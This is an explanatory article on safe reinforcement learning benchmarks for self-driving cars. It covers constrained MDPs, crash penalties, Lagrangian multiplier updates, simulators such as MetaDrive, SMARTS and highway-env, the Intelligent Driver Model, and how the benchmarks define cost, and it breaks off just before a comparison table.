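# Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks for autonomous driving

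## How safe driving is set as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the outcome, and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored higher. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events and must stay under a stated limit. For self-driving cars, the cost comes mostly from crashes and from leaving the road. Researchers compare their methods on benchmarks, which are shared collections of simulated roads, traffic and scoring rules that anyone can use to train and test a driving program.

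### A left turn as a learning problem

One example is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction where no signal stops the other cars. The learning program is the agent, and the car it drives is the ego vehicle. At each time step, perhaps ten times a second, the agent observes the ego vehicle's speed and the positions and speeds of the cars around it, then picks an action (wait, creep forward or go). The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, now usually a neural network. One attempt at the turn is an episode, which ends when the car gets through the junction, crashes or runs out of time.

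The agent also receives a reward at each step, and the sum of rewards over an episode is the return. In a simple version, a completed turn earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Because traffic differs between episodes, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many drives. A crash and a timeout both earn 0, so training will favour a policy that pulls into any gap with some chance of success over one that waits too long.

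### A limit beside the reward

The usual repair is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace its theory to a 1999 work by Eitan Altman. Alongside the reward, the simulator charges a cost at every step, for instance 1 when the car hits something and 0 otherwise (benchmarks differ on which events they charge). Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) for its expected episode cost. The problem is then:

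maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A person chooses the cost limit d before training. Most papers discount both the reward and cost sums, multiplying a reward or cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, a crash 100 steps ahead counts about 0.37 times as much as a crash now.

The main weakness of a limit d on expected cumulative cost is that a policy can meet it and still crash. If d = 0.01 for the left turn and each crash has a cost of 1, then, ignoring the discount, a policy that crashes once in every hundred turns meets the limit exactly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, a software toolkit for driving agents, point out that such a limit inevitably allows some unsafe drives. The stricter alternative requires the ego vehicle to keep at least some safe distance from other cars at every step of every drive. Ray, Achiam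 and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list options in between, such as a cap on the probability that episode cost exceeds some level, or on the average cost of the worst few per cent of drives.

A limit on the expected sum of costs is easier to learn from than a limit at every step, because a sum of costs has the same mathematical form as a sum of rewards and the same algorithms can estimate both. In some situations, no action will satisfy a limit at every step.

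### Fining the crash instead

Before constraints became popular, the standard approach was to use a single score and subtract a fixed penalty for every crash. The agent trained on r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ is a weight the designer picks by hand.

Suppose a completed left turn earns 1 point and a crash carries a penalty of 100. A bold policy that completes 95 per cent of its turns and crashes once in 1,000 scores an average of 0.950 − 0.100 = 0.850 per turn. A cautious policy that completes 85 per cent and crashes once in 100,000 scores 0.850 − 0.001 = 0.849. The penalty is too small here, because the policy with 100 times as many crashes scores higher. But the same penalty is too large at the start of training. An agent that completes four turns in five and crashes in the fifth scores 0.8 − 20 = −19.2, while a car that never leaves the stop line scores 0, so training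 may well settle on not moving.

Published reward functions for driving have been far too lenient on crashes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) used nine reward functions from the research literature to compare a drive that goes well until a crash halfway with one in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the drive that crashed a higher score. Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash under each function before driving scored worse than staying parked. Even under the strictest function, driving could still score higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers. All eight research groups that told them how they had chosen their reward weights had used trial and error.

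A weight that works on one task also doesn't carry over to the next. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25 per cent. With the weight fixed at 0.1, a swimming robot still averaged 32.8 per cent, while a running robot dropped to 13.9 per cent and earned almost no reward. The usable range can also be narrow. In one task from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), agents ran up massive constraint costs at a weight of 1 and never learned to collect any reward at a weight of 5.

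### When accidents are very rare

All of this gets worse as the target gets stricter. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, put the difficulty into a short lemma. Let an accident happen with probability p and give a return of −r, and let every other drive return something between −1 and 1. Accidents then lower the expected return by pr. If pr is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more manoeuvres comes out ahead, so r has to be much larger than 1/p. But the variance of the return, which measures how widely it scatters from drive to drive, is then at least

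(p − p²)r² − 2p(1 − p)r − (1 − p)² ≈ pr²

In the table, r is 10/p, so accidents lower the return by 10 points on average, which clearly outweighs anything the agent can gain elsewhere. The last column gives the number of drives needed to estimate the expected return with a standard error of 1, which is still large when ordinary returns lie between −1 and 1.

| Accident probability p | Penalty r | Variance, about pr² | Standard deviation | Drives needed |
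|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 316 | 100 thousand |
| 1 in a million | 10⁷ | 10⁸ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 316,000 | 100 billion |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use one in a billion as an example of p, the probability of an accident on a drive. On average, the agent must complete 1/p drives before it has an accident to learn from. Learning also requires estimating the direction in which to change the policy, which is even harder than estimating the expected return when returns vary so widely.

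They concluded that hard safety constraints belong outside the learned part. In their design, a learned policy outputs only "desires": a target speed, a position in the lane, and whether to give way to each other vehicle, go first or keep clear. A conventional planner, which involves no learning, then searches for the path that best fits those desires while staying on the road and away from every other car's predicted position. In the left turn, the network would choose which gap to aim for and the planner would reject any path that met an oncoming car. The safety guarantee depends on how accurately the system predicts what other cars will do. The trial they reported was a merge in a simulator built on proprietary software. They described it as a demonstration, and others could not reproduce it.

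Advocates of the constrained formulation answer that designers shouldn't choose the fine at all. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of robot tasks for this kind of research, explained the idea with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that designers can't work out the right fine for a desired level of safety before training.

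This reply addresses the choice of weight but not the rarity of accidents. To check whether a policy stays within a limit of one crash in a billion drives, an algorithm still has to sample on the order of a billion drives. The automatically chosen fine would also have to grow to the same enormous size and would cause the same variance. Constrained methods are workable on benchmarks partly because the limits are much looser. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 for most of the methods in their toolkit.

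### The Lagrangian method

The commonest way to adjust the fine during training borrows an old device from constrained optimisation, the Lagrange multiplier. It folds the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between two moves. It improves the policy on the penalised reward r − λc, exactly as if λ were a fixed fine. Then, more slowly, it corrects λ by the rule

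new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where J_C is the episode cost measured in recent drives and η is a step size. While the policy is over the limit λ rises, and while it is under the limit λ falls, though never below zero. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as a price: a high value at the end of training means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to keep its cost down.

Three updates worked by hand show how the multiplier λ behaves. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the manual of a code library, gives a cost limit of 25, a starting λ of 0.001, a step size of 0.035 and a first measured cost of 50. Limits this high suit robot tasks in which cost accumulates over many steps. Suppose the measured cost then drops to 30 and then to 15. The library scores each action by its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage, and divides the result by 1 + λ, so the weight on cost is λ/(1 + λ).

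| Update | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | New λ | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50 | +25 | 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876 | 47% |
| 2 | 30 | +5 | 0.876 + 0.035 × 5 = 1.051 | 51% |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | 1.051 − 0.035 × 10 = 0.701 | 41% |

In the second update, λ keeps rising even though the cost has already fallen by 20, because the rule raises λ whenever the policy is over the limit. By the time λ starts to fall, the policy may have become far too cautious. As λ falls, the cost rises again. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced violations during training to these swings. Their version of the rule also adjusts λ according to the current size of the excess and how fast the cost is changing, as an industrial controller does.

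The step size η and the starting value of λ still need some hand-tuning. In *How to Learn from Risk*, Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) trained a driving agent with a starting multiplier of 100, a step size of 1 and a threshold of 0.001. They updated the multiplier every 2,000 steps for two million steps, or 1,000 times. If each violation counts as 1 and 1 per cent of episodes contain one throughout training, λ rises from 100 to 109 over the whole run. Its value then depends mostly on where it started, so it acts much like a fixed penalty.

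The finished policy is also not guaranteed to stay within its cost limit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran the plain rule and the controller version on eight robot tasks, ten times each. In one task, a robot had to get past hazards to reach a goal, with a cost limit of 10. The plain rule finished with an average cost of 9.06 and a return of 6.62, while the controller version finished with a cost of 27.47 and a return of 22.34. Neither rule was consistently best, and the ranking on a single task could change with the cost limit. Still, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier approach as the most widely used in the field, and driving researchers continue to build on it, for example in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making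 for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026).

### Other families of method

Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimisation keeps each policy update small and recalculates the multiplier each time, so every intermediate policy should come close to staying within the limit. In theory, this is better than waiting for a multiplier to settle, but Ray and colleagues found that it did worse than the Lagrangian methods on OpenAI's robot tasks.

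A safety layer sits between the policy and the car. It changes each action only as little as needed to keep a predicted safety measure, such as the distance to an obstacle, within bounds at the next step. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal et al., 2018) trains the predictor beforehand on logged data. Recovery methods train a second policy solely to reduce risk, and switch to it when the estimated danger passes a threshold.

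Feasible actor-critic methods replace the single multiplier with one for each situation, which brings the Lagrangian approach closer to enforcing a limit at every step. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) combines a learned driving policy with a conventional planner and uses these multipliers as a danger signal. A multiplier is zero in a safe situation, is finite on the boundary, and grows without bound where no safe action is left.

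Offline learning trains the policy only on a fixed set of recorded drives, with no new driving until the test. Most methods in SafeRL-Kit also reuse old experience, but they keep adding to it in the simulator.

### Why training starts in a simulator

All of these methods except offline learning require the agent to drive before it can drive well. Dalal and colleagues note that an agent which learns from penalties has to break the limit often enough for the penalties to take effect. The driving agent of Schmidt and colleagues chose its actions at random for its first 50,000 steps. In a simulator, the agent can restart after a crash and repeat the same left turn thousands of times with different traffic, which matters when the events of interest are rare. Ray and colleagues, however, expected human behaviour to prove so hard to simulate that training would have to move into the real world.

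## The road layouts and the simulated traffic

The left turn is one of a few manoeuvres that recur across driving benchmarks, each requiring a different decision. Schmidt and colleagues trained their agent on six: a left turn, a right turn, a roundabout, and three stretches of highway on which the car has to merge, drive straight on or take one branch of a split. They built all six in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that models each car individually. The streets for the two turns and the roundabout come from Town03, a map supplied with CARLA, a driving simulator with detailed 3D graphics. In every scenario, the agent gets a fixed route and must reach its end without a collision.

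### Six manoeuvres

Both turns test how the car chooses a gap in traffic. A car turning left must cross the oncoming traffic through a gap, while a car turning right only has to join the traffic already on the new road. In both cases, a gap long enough for a car at full speed may be too short for one starting from rest.

At a roundabout, the ego vehicle gives way to the cars already circling, enters through a gap, and shares the ring with cars that enter from other arms. It then also has to choose the correct exit. Schmidt and colleagues subtract 100 points for a crash or for leaving the route, which includes missing the exit.

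In a highway merge, the ego vehicle must fit its speed and timing to the traffic it is joining. At a split, it must be in the correct lane before the road divides, and each gap it passes up leaves less road for another attempt. Plain highway driving has no junction and no deadline for changing lanes, so the ego vehicle follows other cars and changes lanes when that helps, until it reaches the end of the road.

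### What the agent sees and chooses

At each step in these scenarios, the agent picks one of eight actions: carry on as before, move one lane to the left, move one lane to the right, or adopt a target speed of 0, 3.5, 7, 10.5 or 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). The simulation then moves the car along the centre of the chosen lane, so the agent doesn't steer. In the left turn, the agent only has to decide when to switch from a target speed of 0 to a higher one.

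Schmidt and colleagues chose such actions because a person can understand each one on its own, whereas a single movement of the steering wheel means little without the movements before and after it. These actions also make the task easier because the ego vehicle can't leave the road, so the only possible driving errors are collisions and wrong turns.

The agent observes its own position, heading, speed and target speed. For every other car within a certain radius, it receives the distance and the relative position, speed and angle. It also receives a series of points marking the lane ahead and a set of values showing which lane switches are available. These numbers come straight from the simulator, so the agent doesn't have to recognise cars in camera images or estimate their speed.

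### Four ways to vary the traffic

If the same cars arrived at the same moments in every episode, an agent could memorise when to go. Schmidt and colleagues therefore randomise the traffic in four ways:

- **Arrivals.** Cars appear at each entry to the scene with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, which differs between scenarios and entry points. If the simulator makes one draw per second, a car arrives every 1.7 to 5 seconds on average.
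- **Preferred speed.** A random factor multiplies the speed at which other drivers want to travel, normally the speed limit. The factor comes from a bell curve with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 1, and any value outside the range 0.4 to 2.0 moves to the nearer end.
- **Emergency stops.** Every 3 seconds, a random car within a 60-degree cone in front of the ego vehicle brakes hard.
- **Speed changes.** At every time step, a random car in the same cone changes its desired speed for 3 seconds. The size of the change is also random, with a standard deviation of 5 m/s.

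About 38 per cent of draws from that bell curve fall below 0.4 and about 10 per cent fall above 2.0, so the limits on preferred speed change almost half of the draws. If every car gets its own draw, then on a street with a limit of 50 km/h, almost two in five drivers want to drive at exactly 20 km/h and about one in ten at exactly 100 km/h. That is a wider mix than on most real streets, and it forces the agent to look at each car's actual speed.

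The emergency stops are also far more frequent than in ordinary traffic, with up to ten in a 30-second drive. Schmidt and colleagues included the stops and the speed changes because these noticeably improved safety in early experiments.

### Maps assembled from blocks

An agent trained on six fixed layouts may learn the layouts themselves, however much the traffic varies. Li, Peng and colleagues raised this objection to existing simulators, including CARLA with its roughly ten hand-designed towns, in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*. They built PGDrive, a simulator that generates its own maps. The same group developed it into MetaDrive, which their 2021 paper *MetaDrive* describes as able to generate an unlimited number of driving scenarios.

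MetaDrive assembles each map from seven types of road block:

| Block | Layout | What the ego vehicle has to do there |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | A road with a chosen length, width and number of lanes | Follow other cars and change lane |
| Ramp | An entry or exit beside the rightmost lane | Merge, or leave in time |
| Fork | Extra lanes that split off or join | Pick the correct lane |
| Roundabout | A ring with four exits | Give way, then leave |
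| Curve | A bend of adjustable sharpness | Steer and control speed |
| T-intersection | Three arms | Turn through other traffic |
| Intersection | Four arms with two-way traffic | Turn across oncoming cars |

Each block has sockets, which are short pieces of straight road where another block can attach. A T-intersection has three sockets and a roundabout has four. Each type of block also has its own parameters, such as the number of lanes, the lane width or the radius of a turn. The program draws these at random within set bounds, so two maps with the same sequence of blocks can differ in shape.

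The program adds one block at a time and backs up when it gets stuck. Suppose that it has to build a map of three blocks:

1. It picks a block type at random, with equal chances for each type, and gets a curve. It draws the sharpness and the number of lanes and places the curve on the empty map.
2. It picks again and gets a roundabout. It chooses one socket on the roundabout and one on the curve, and rotates the roundabout until the two line up. No lanes cross, so the roundabout stays.
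3. The third pick is a four-way intersection. The program attaches it to a free socket of the roundabout, but one arm of the intersection runs across the curve. The program discards the intersection and picks a new block, with a new type, new measurements and new sockets.
4. If a set number of attempts all fail, the roundabout may have left no room for a third block. The program then removes the roundabout, returns to the map that contained only the curve, and looks for a different second block.
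5. When three blocks fit together without any crossing, the map is complete.

Without the backtracking in step 4, one badly placed roundabout could prevent the map from ever being completed. Users who want a particular test can fix the order of the blocks, such as a ramp followed by a fork, and randomize only their measurements.

An agent in MetaDrive has more to learn than one in the scenarios of Schmidt and colleagues because it controls the steering, accelerator and brake directly. It can therefore run off the road, and is likely to do so early in training. PGDrive allowed steering angles of up to 40 degrees and moved the simulation forward in steps of 0.1 seconds.

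The agent's main input is a ring of 240 readings, like those of a laser scanner. Each gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, up to 50 metres away, so a car hidden behind a lorry doesn't appear. The agent also receives its own speed, heading and steering, its distance from the edges of the road, and the relative positions of upcoming checkpoints, which lie about 50 metres apart along the route.

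### Obstacles and traffic on generated maps

For research on safe driving, MetaDrive scatters traffic cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles across the road. The density of these obstacles sets the difficulty, and hitting one adds to the episode cost. Unlike other moving cars, the obstacles can't brake or swerve, so only the agent can prevent a collision with them.

The simulator has two modes for moving traffic. In respawn mode, cars start at random points on the map and drive to their own destinations. When a car reaches its destination, the simulator moves it to a free starting point, which keeps traffic density roughly constant. In trigger mode, cars stay still until the ego vehicle enters a certain zone. At an intersection, for example, the waiting cars set off when the ego vehicle arrives.

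With respawning traffic, the ego vehicle may reach an empty intersection and pass through without having to decide anything. This happens less often in trigger mode, so each episode contains more interaction to learn from. But the ego vehicle also meets other cars at junctions more often than it would on an ordinary trip, so a crash rate measured in trigger mode doesn't represent the crash rate per kilometre of normal driving.

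PGDrive measured traffic density as the number of cars per lane per 10 metres. At a density of 0.1, a map with 500 metres of road and an average of three lanes has 0.1 × 500 × 3 / 10 = 15 cars, or one car per lane every 100 metres. The simulator also randomly chose each car's type, target speed and driving style, which could be aggressive or conservative.

### Overtaking and unsignalled junctions in SMARTS

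*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses a third simulator, SMARTS, with three scenarios in which cars interact heavily. Two of them take place at an intersection and a T-junction without traffic lights, where the ego vehicle must turn left across other traffic and then move to the right-hand lane to reach its goal. In the third, the ego vehicle must overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway and return to its original lane while other cars change lanes freely.

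Once every 0.25 seconds, the agent sets a steering rate and an acceleration of up to 6.5 m/s² in either direction. An episode lasts at most 60 seconds, or 240 decisions. Li, Kooij and Spaan introduced these limits because the default settings in SMARTS let a car stop from top speed within a tenth of a second. An agent with such strong brakes could drive at a queue and still stop in time, so it would never need to learn to slow down early.

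### highway-env and Driver Dojo

The simplest of these simulators is highway-env. The Farama Foundation's *HighwayEnv Documentation* lists ten environments, including a highway, a merge, a roundabout, an intersection, an exit and a U-turn. In the default highway task, according to its own documentation page, the ego vehicle shares four lanes with 50 other vehicles for 40 seconds and earns reward for speeds between 20 and 30 m/s. The agent makes one decision per second. At 25 m/s the car covers 25 metres between decisions, so the agent chooses tactics, such as when to overtake, and a built-in controller drives the car.

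*Driver Dojo* (Rietsch, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which is built on SUMO, is designed to vary both the roads and the drivers. Its core scenarios are roundabouts, intersections, and entering, driving along and leaving a highway. An intersection can have three, four or five arms that meet at irregular angles, with one to three lanes in each direction. The program slightly distorts roundabouts, since real ones are often not perfectly round. The team overlaps with that of Schmidt and colleagues, who cite *Driver Dojo* when describing their own environment.

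Driver Dojo creates 200 driver types by randomising 34 characteristics, such as acceleration, willingness to overtake and impatience, and assigns one type to each car that enters the scene. Some drivers overlook a car that is crossing a junction, and others roll over the stop line and wait inside the junction. Rietsch and colleagues contrast this with MetaDrive, which they describe as running all its traffic on one set of fixed parameters. Li and colleagues write, however, that MetaDrive users can customise or randomise each car's type, engine and behaviour. Whether drivers vary in a given MetaDrive experiment therefore depends on its settings.

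### The Intelligent Driver Model

However varied the drivers are, each simulated car needs a rule for how hard to accelerate or brake behind the car ahead. The rule that comes up most often in these benchmarks is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, published it in 2000 to reproduce the traffic jams they had found in data from German motorways. A car's acceleration is

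acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like to reach, a its maximum acceleration, and s the gap to the car ahead, measured from bumper to bumper. The desired gap s\* is

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

where s₀ is the gap that drivers leave in a standing queue, T is the time headway (how many seconds behind the car ahead the driver wants to stay), Δv is the closing speed, and b is a comfortable rate of braking.

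The first two terms in the square brackets give the car's behavior on an empty road. A stationary car accelerates at the full rate a, and the acceleration falls to zero as v approaches v₀. The last term accounts for the car ahead. It is small while the actual gap s is much longer than the desired gap s\*, and it grows with the square of s\*/s as the gap shrinks. The desired gap gets longer when the follower is catching up with the car ahead, so the follower starts to brake well before it gets close.

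Treiber and colleagues describe the IDM as collision-free, and their analysis of a car approaching a standing obstacle shows why. Let k be the constant braking that would stop the car exactly at the obstacle, and let b be the comfortable braking rate. The car brakes at about k²/b. If k is less than b, the car brakes more gently than k at first and harder later. If k is twice b, the car brakes at 2k, twice as hard as necessary, which reduces the braking it still needs and prevents a crash.

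The formula also contains no reaction time, so a simulated follower responds to a change in the gap by the simulator's next time step at the latest.

### A cut-in, worked through

Suppose that the ego vehicle changes lane without care and ends up 20 metres in front of another car. The follower is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and would like to reach 20 m/s, while the ego vehicle is doing only 10 m/s, so the closing speed is 5 m/s. Let the follower have a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², a time headway of 1.5 seconds and a minimum gap of 2 metres. Its desired gap is then

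s\* = 2 + 15 × 1.5 + (15 × 5) / (2√2) = 2 + 22.5 + 26.5 = 51.0 metres

and its acceleration is

1 × [1 − (15/20)⁴ − (51.0/20)²] = 1 − 0.32 − 6.51 = −5.8 m/s²

The follower brakes at almost three times the model's comfortable deceleration. More than half of the desired gap comes from the closing speed. If the ego vehicle had matched the follower's speed before changing lane, the desired gap would have been 24.5 metres and the follower would have braked at 0.8 m/s².

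*Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) gives a formula for the gentlest constant braking that avoids contact. When the car ahead keeps a steady speed, this is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. Here that is 25/40, or about 0.6 m/s², so the IDM follower brakes about nine times as hard as necessary. The table repeats both calculations for other gaps, keeping everything else the same.

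| Gap after the cut-in | IDM braking | Gentlest braking that avoids contact |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
| 20 m | 5.8 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| 10 m | 25.3 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
| 5 m | 103.4 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

No real car can brake at 25 or 103 m/s². In their simulations, Kesting and colleagues capped braking at 8 m/s², which they took to be the physical limit. Even with that cap, a follower that is 5 m/s faster and reacts instantly closes the gap by only 1.6 metres before the speeds match (5²/(2 × 8)). In this example, the ego vehicle could therefore cut in 2 metres ahead of the follower without being hit. A human driver who needed one second to react would close the gap by another 5 metres before braking, and would hit the ego vehicle.

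Kesting and colleagues regarded this behaviour as a flaw. When they simulated a mild cut-in, with both cars at 80 km/h and 10 metres apart, the IDM car braked at the full 8 m/s². Human drivers react more calmly because they trust the car ahead not to stop suddenly for no reason. The researchers wanted a rule for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, and no customer would accept emergency braking at every lane change. Their modified rule kept braking in the mild case within the comfortable limit of 2 m/s².

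Simulated traffic that reacts to avoid crashes can mask unsafe driving by the ego vehicle. When the ego vehicle cuts in dangerously and the vehicle behind avoids a crash, the simulator records no collision. An agent that learns only from collisions then gets no signal that the cut-in was dangerous.

### Which rule each simulator uses

The IDM is common in these benchmarks but not universal. The table gives the rules for the other cars' speed and lane changes.

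| Benchmark | Rule for speed | Rule for changing lane |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, generated maps | IDM by default | MOBIL |
| highway-env | IDM | MOBIL |
| Driver Dojo | Extended IDM | SUMO's lane-change model, varied by driver |
| Scenarios of Schmidt and colleagues | A SUMO model, not named | SUMO's lane-change model |
| SMARTS scenarios of Li, Kooij and Spaan | Several preset models with varied parameters | Instantaneous, from SUMO |

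Under the MOBIL rule, a car changes lane only if the move leaves enough room to accelerate and brake safely and brings an overall gain in acceleration. The Farama Foundation explains that MOBIL in highway-env also counts the acceleration of nearby vehicles, so simulated drivers avoid lane changes that would hold up others. Its *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* gives these cars a maximum acceleration of 6 m/s², more than four times the 1.4 m/s² that Kesting and colleagues assumed for an ordinary car.

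SUMO offers a choice of car-following rules, and the default is the Krauss model, according to DLR, the German aerospace centre that develops SUMO. Under this model, each car picks a speed from which it could still stop in time if the car ahead braked. Passenger cars normally brake at no more than 4.5 m/s², which is a hard limit in the Krauss model and a looser one in the IDM. Schmidt and colleagues don't name their choice, so it may have been the default or the Extended IDM of the related Driver Dojo. The difference matters little for the cut-in. Treiber and colleagues note that the Krauss model, like the IDM, produces no accidents, so a following car tries to avoid the ego vehicle in both cases.

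Long time steps can weaken that protection. DLR's *Extended Intelligent Driver Model*, a page of the SUMO manual, recommends steps of 0.05 to 0.5 seconds for this rule and warns that longer ones can cause unwanted emergency braking and collisions. Driver Dojo's experiments used steps of 0.2 seconds, within that range. According to the same page, the extended rule allows shorter safe gaps than the original, for example when changing lane, so Driver Dojo's traffic should be somewhat less cautious than MetaDrive's.

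### When a random driver does well

Simulated traffic can make up for the ego vehicle's mistakes. On Highway-Drive, their plain highway scenario, Schmidt and colleagues found that a policy that chose its actions at random performed competitively with the trained agents. They suggest this is because a random policy tends to drive more slowly than the surrounding traffic, and because the other cars' lane-changing rule can compensate for its random lane changes fairly easily.

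The action set helps to explain the first reason. An agent that picks among the five target speeds at random aims for 7 m/s on average, or about 25 km/h, so it rarely catches up with another car. Nearly all the danger comes from behind, where every simulated driver reacts immediately and brakes as hard as necessary. On a real highway, a car that wandered between lanes at 25 km/h would be a serious hazard.

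The random policy was "competitive" with trained agents that were themselves unsafe on this road, crashing in 16 to 38 per cent of test episodes, depending on the method. Schmidt and colleagues also list no crash rate for the random policy in their table of results, so the finding doesn't show that random driving was safe. But because a random policy can compete on Highway-Drive, a decent score there is weak evidence of driving skill, and any benchmark should report how a random policy does on each of its scenarios.

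A car-following rule also protects the ego vehicle from only some collisions. It sets how a car responds to the vehicle ahead in its lane, and Treiber and colleagues developed theirs for a single lane without lane changes. The rule keeps other cars from hitting the ego vehicle from behind, but it doesn't stop the ego vehicle from hitting the car ahead. When the ego vehicle turns left, an oncoming car isn't following it, so whether that car brakes depends on separate junction rules. Turns and roundabouts should therefore reveal more about an agent than a plain highway does.

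### Traffic that forgives less

Several of the design choices described above create dangers that other drivers can't remove. Schmidt and colleagues place emergency stops in front of the ego vehicle, so the agent itself has to keep its distance. MetaDrive's cones and broken-down vehicles don't react. Driver Dojo's inattentive drivers may pull out at a junction even when the ego vehicle has the right of way.

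In the SMARTS overtaking scenario, cars change lane instantaneously under a simplified rule taken from SUMO, so a car can appear in front of the ego vehicle without a turn signal or any sideways drift. Li, Kooij and Spaan say this is why all the methods they tested were less safe at overtaking than at the two junctions. Suppose a car appears 10 metres ahead, travelling 10 m/s slower than the ego vehicle. Under their limits on the ego vehicle, an agent that has just made a decision can't respond for 0.25 seconds, and by then the gap is 7.5 metres. Avoiding contact by braking would take 100/15, or about 6.7 m/s², but the vehicle can brake at no more than 6.5 m/s². The agent can still move into the other lane if it is free, but some collisions in this scenario may be impossible for any driver to prevent.

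In *Building Safer Autonomous Agents by Leveraging Risky Driving Behavior Knowledge*, Rana and Malhi (2021) made highway-env's traffic riskier. They argued that simulators often let vehicles interact only in conservative ways, although real drivers can be tired or inexperienced. In five of the tasks, they gave other cars random acceleration and steering that violated MOBIL's two tests. They also increased the number of cars in stages, from 50 to 150 on the highway, 10 to 30 at the intersection, and 5 to 15 at the roundabout. They trained one set of agents in the risky traffic and another in regular traffic, then tested both sets in both kinds. The agents trained in risky traffic earned more reward on average, and the difference grew as the number of cars increased.

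## What the benchmarks count as a cost

The cost function determines which events an agent has to avoid, and benchmarks define it differently even when they share a simulator. A cost function that counts only collisions, for example, assigns the ego vehicle no cost for a reckless cut-in if the car behind brakes hard enough to prevent a crash.

MetaDrive alone has at least three cost functions. In the original safe-driving task, Li and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to every time step in which the ego vehicle touches another vehicle, an obstacle, a pavement or a building. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) assigns a cost of 1 to every step in which the vehicle collides or is off the road. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also counts speeding.

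Two studies that use highway-env also assign a cost to danger before any contact occurs. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) predict the paths of cars at an intersection and assign a cost to predicted collisions. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) train several cars to merge cooperatively and assign each one a cost for closing in on a neighbour.

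A dash in the table means that the description of the task doesn't settle the point.

| Benchmark | Event | Size of cost | How often | Does the drive end? | Penalty in the reward too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Crash | 1 | Once | Yes | −100 |
| MetaDrive, safe-driving task | Contact with a vehicle, obstacle, pavement or building | 1 | Every time step | Not after hitting a vehicle or obstacle | −5 if the drive ends in a crash or off the road |
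| MetaDrive, Huang and colleagues | Collision, leaving the road | 1 | Every time step | No | – |
| MetaDrive, offline data of Liu and colleagues | Collision, leaving the road, speeding | – | – | – | – |
| SMARTS, Li, Kooij and Spaan | Collision, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side, leaving the route | 10 | Once for the first three | Yes, except after leaving the route | No |
| Leng and colleagues | Predicted collision | Rises with the ego vehicle's speed | Every time step | – | −50 for an actual collision |
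| Teng and colleagues | Collision | 1, times a weight | – | – | −1, times a weight |
| Teng and colleagues | Closing in on the car ahead or behind | Rises as contact gets nearer in time | Every time step | No | Short gaps ahead lower the reward |

The same mistake can count as a safety violation in one benchmark and a failed task in another. Taking the wrong exit adds 10 to the cost in SMARTS. In the scenarios of Schmidt and colleagues, it reduces the reward by 100 but adds nothing to the cost.

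Counting a crash as 10 instead of 1 doesn't change which policies are within the cost limit, provided the limit and all other costs are also multiplied by ten. It does change the speed of training under the plain Lagrangian rule. With the same step size, the multiplier rises ten times as fast because the excess over the limit is ten times as large. The multiplier is then applied to a crash cost that is also ten times as large, so the penalty for a crash grows a hundred times as fast.

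### Counting time steps or counting events

Under MetaDrive's rule, an ego vehicle that scrapes along a crash barrier for twelve time steps incurs a cost of 12, while a violent impact that throws the car clear within one step incurs a cost of 1. The next table compares three ways of counting, with a unit cost of 1 in each.

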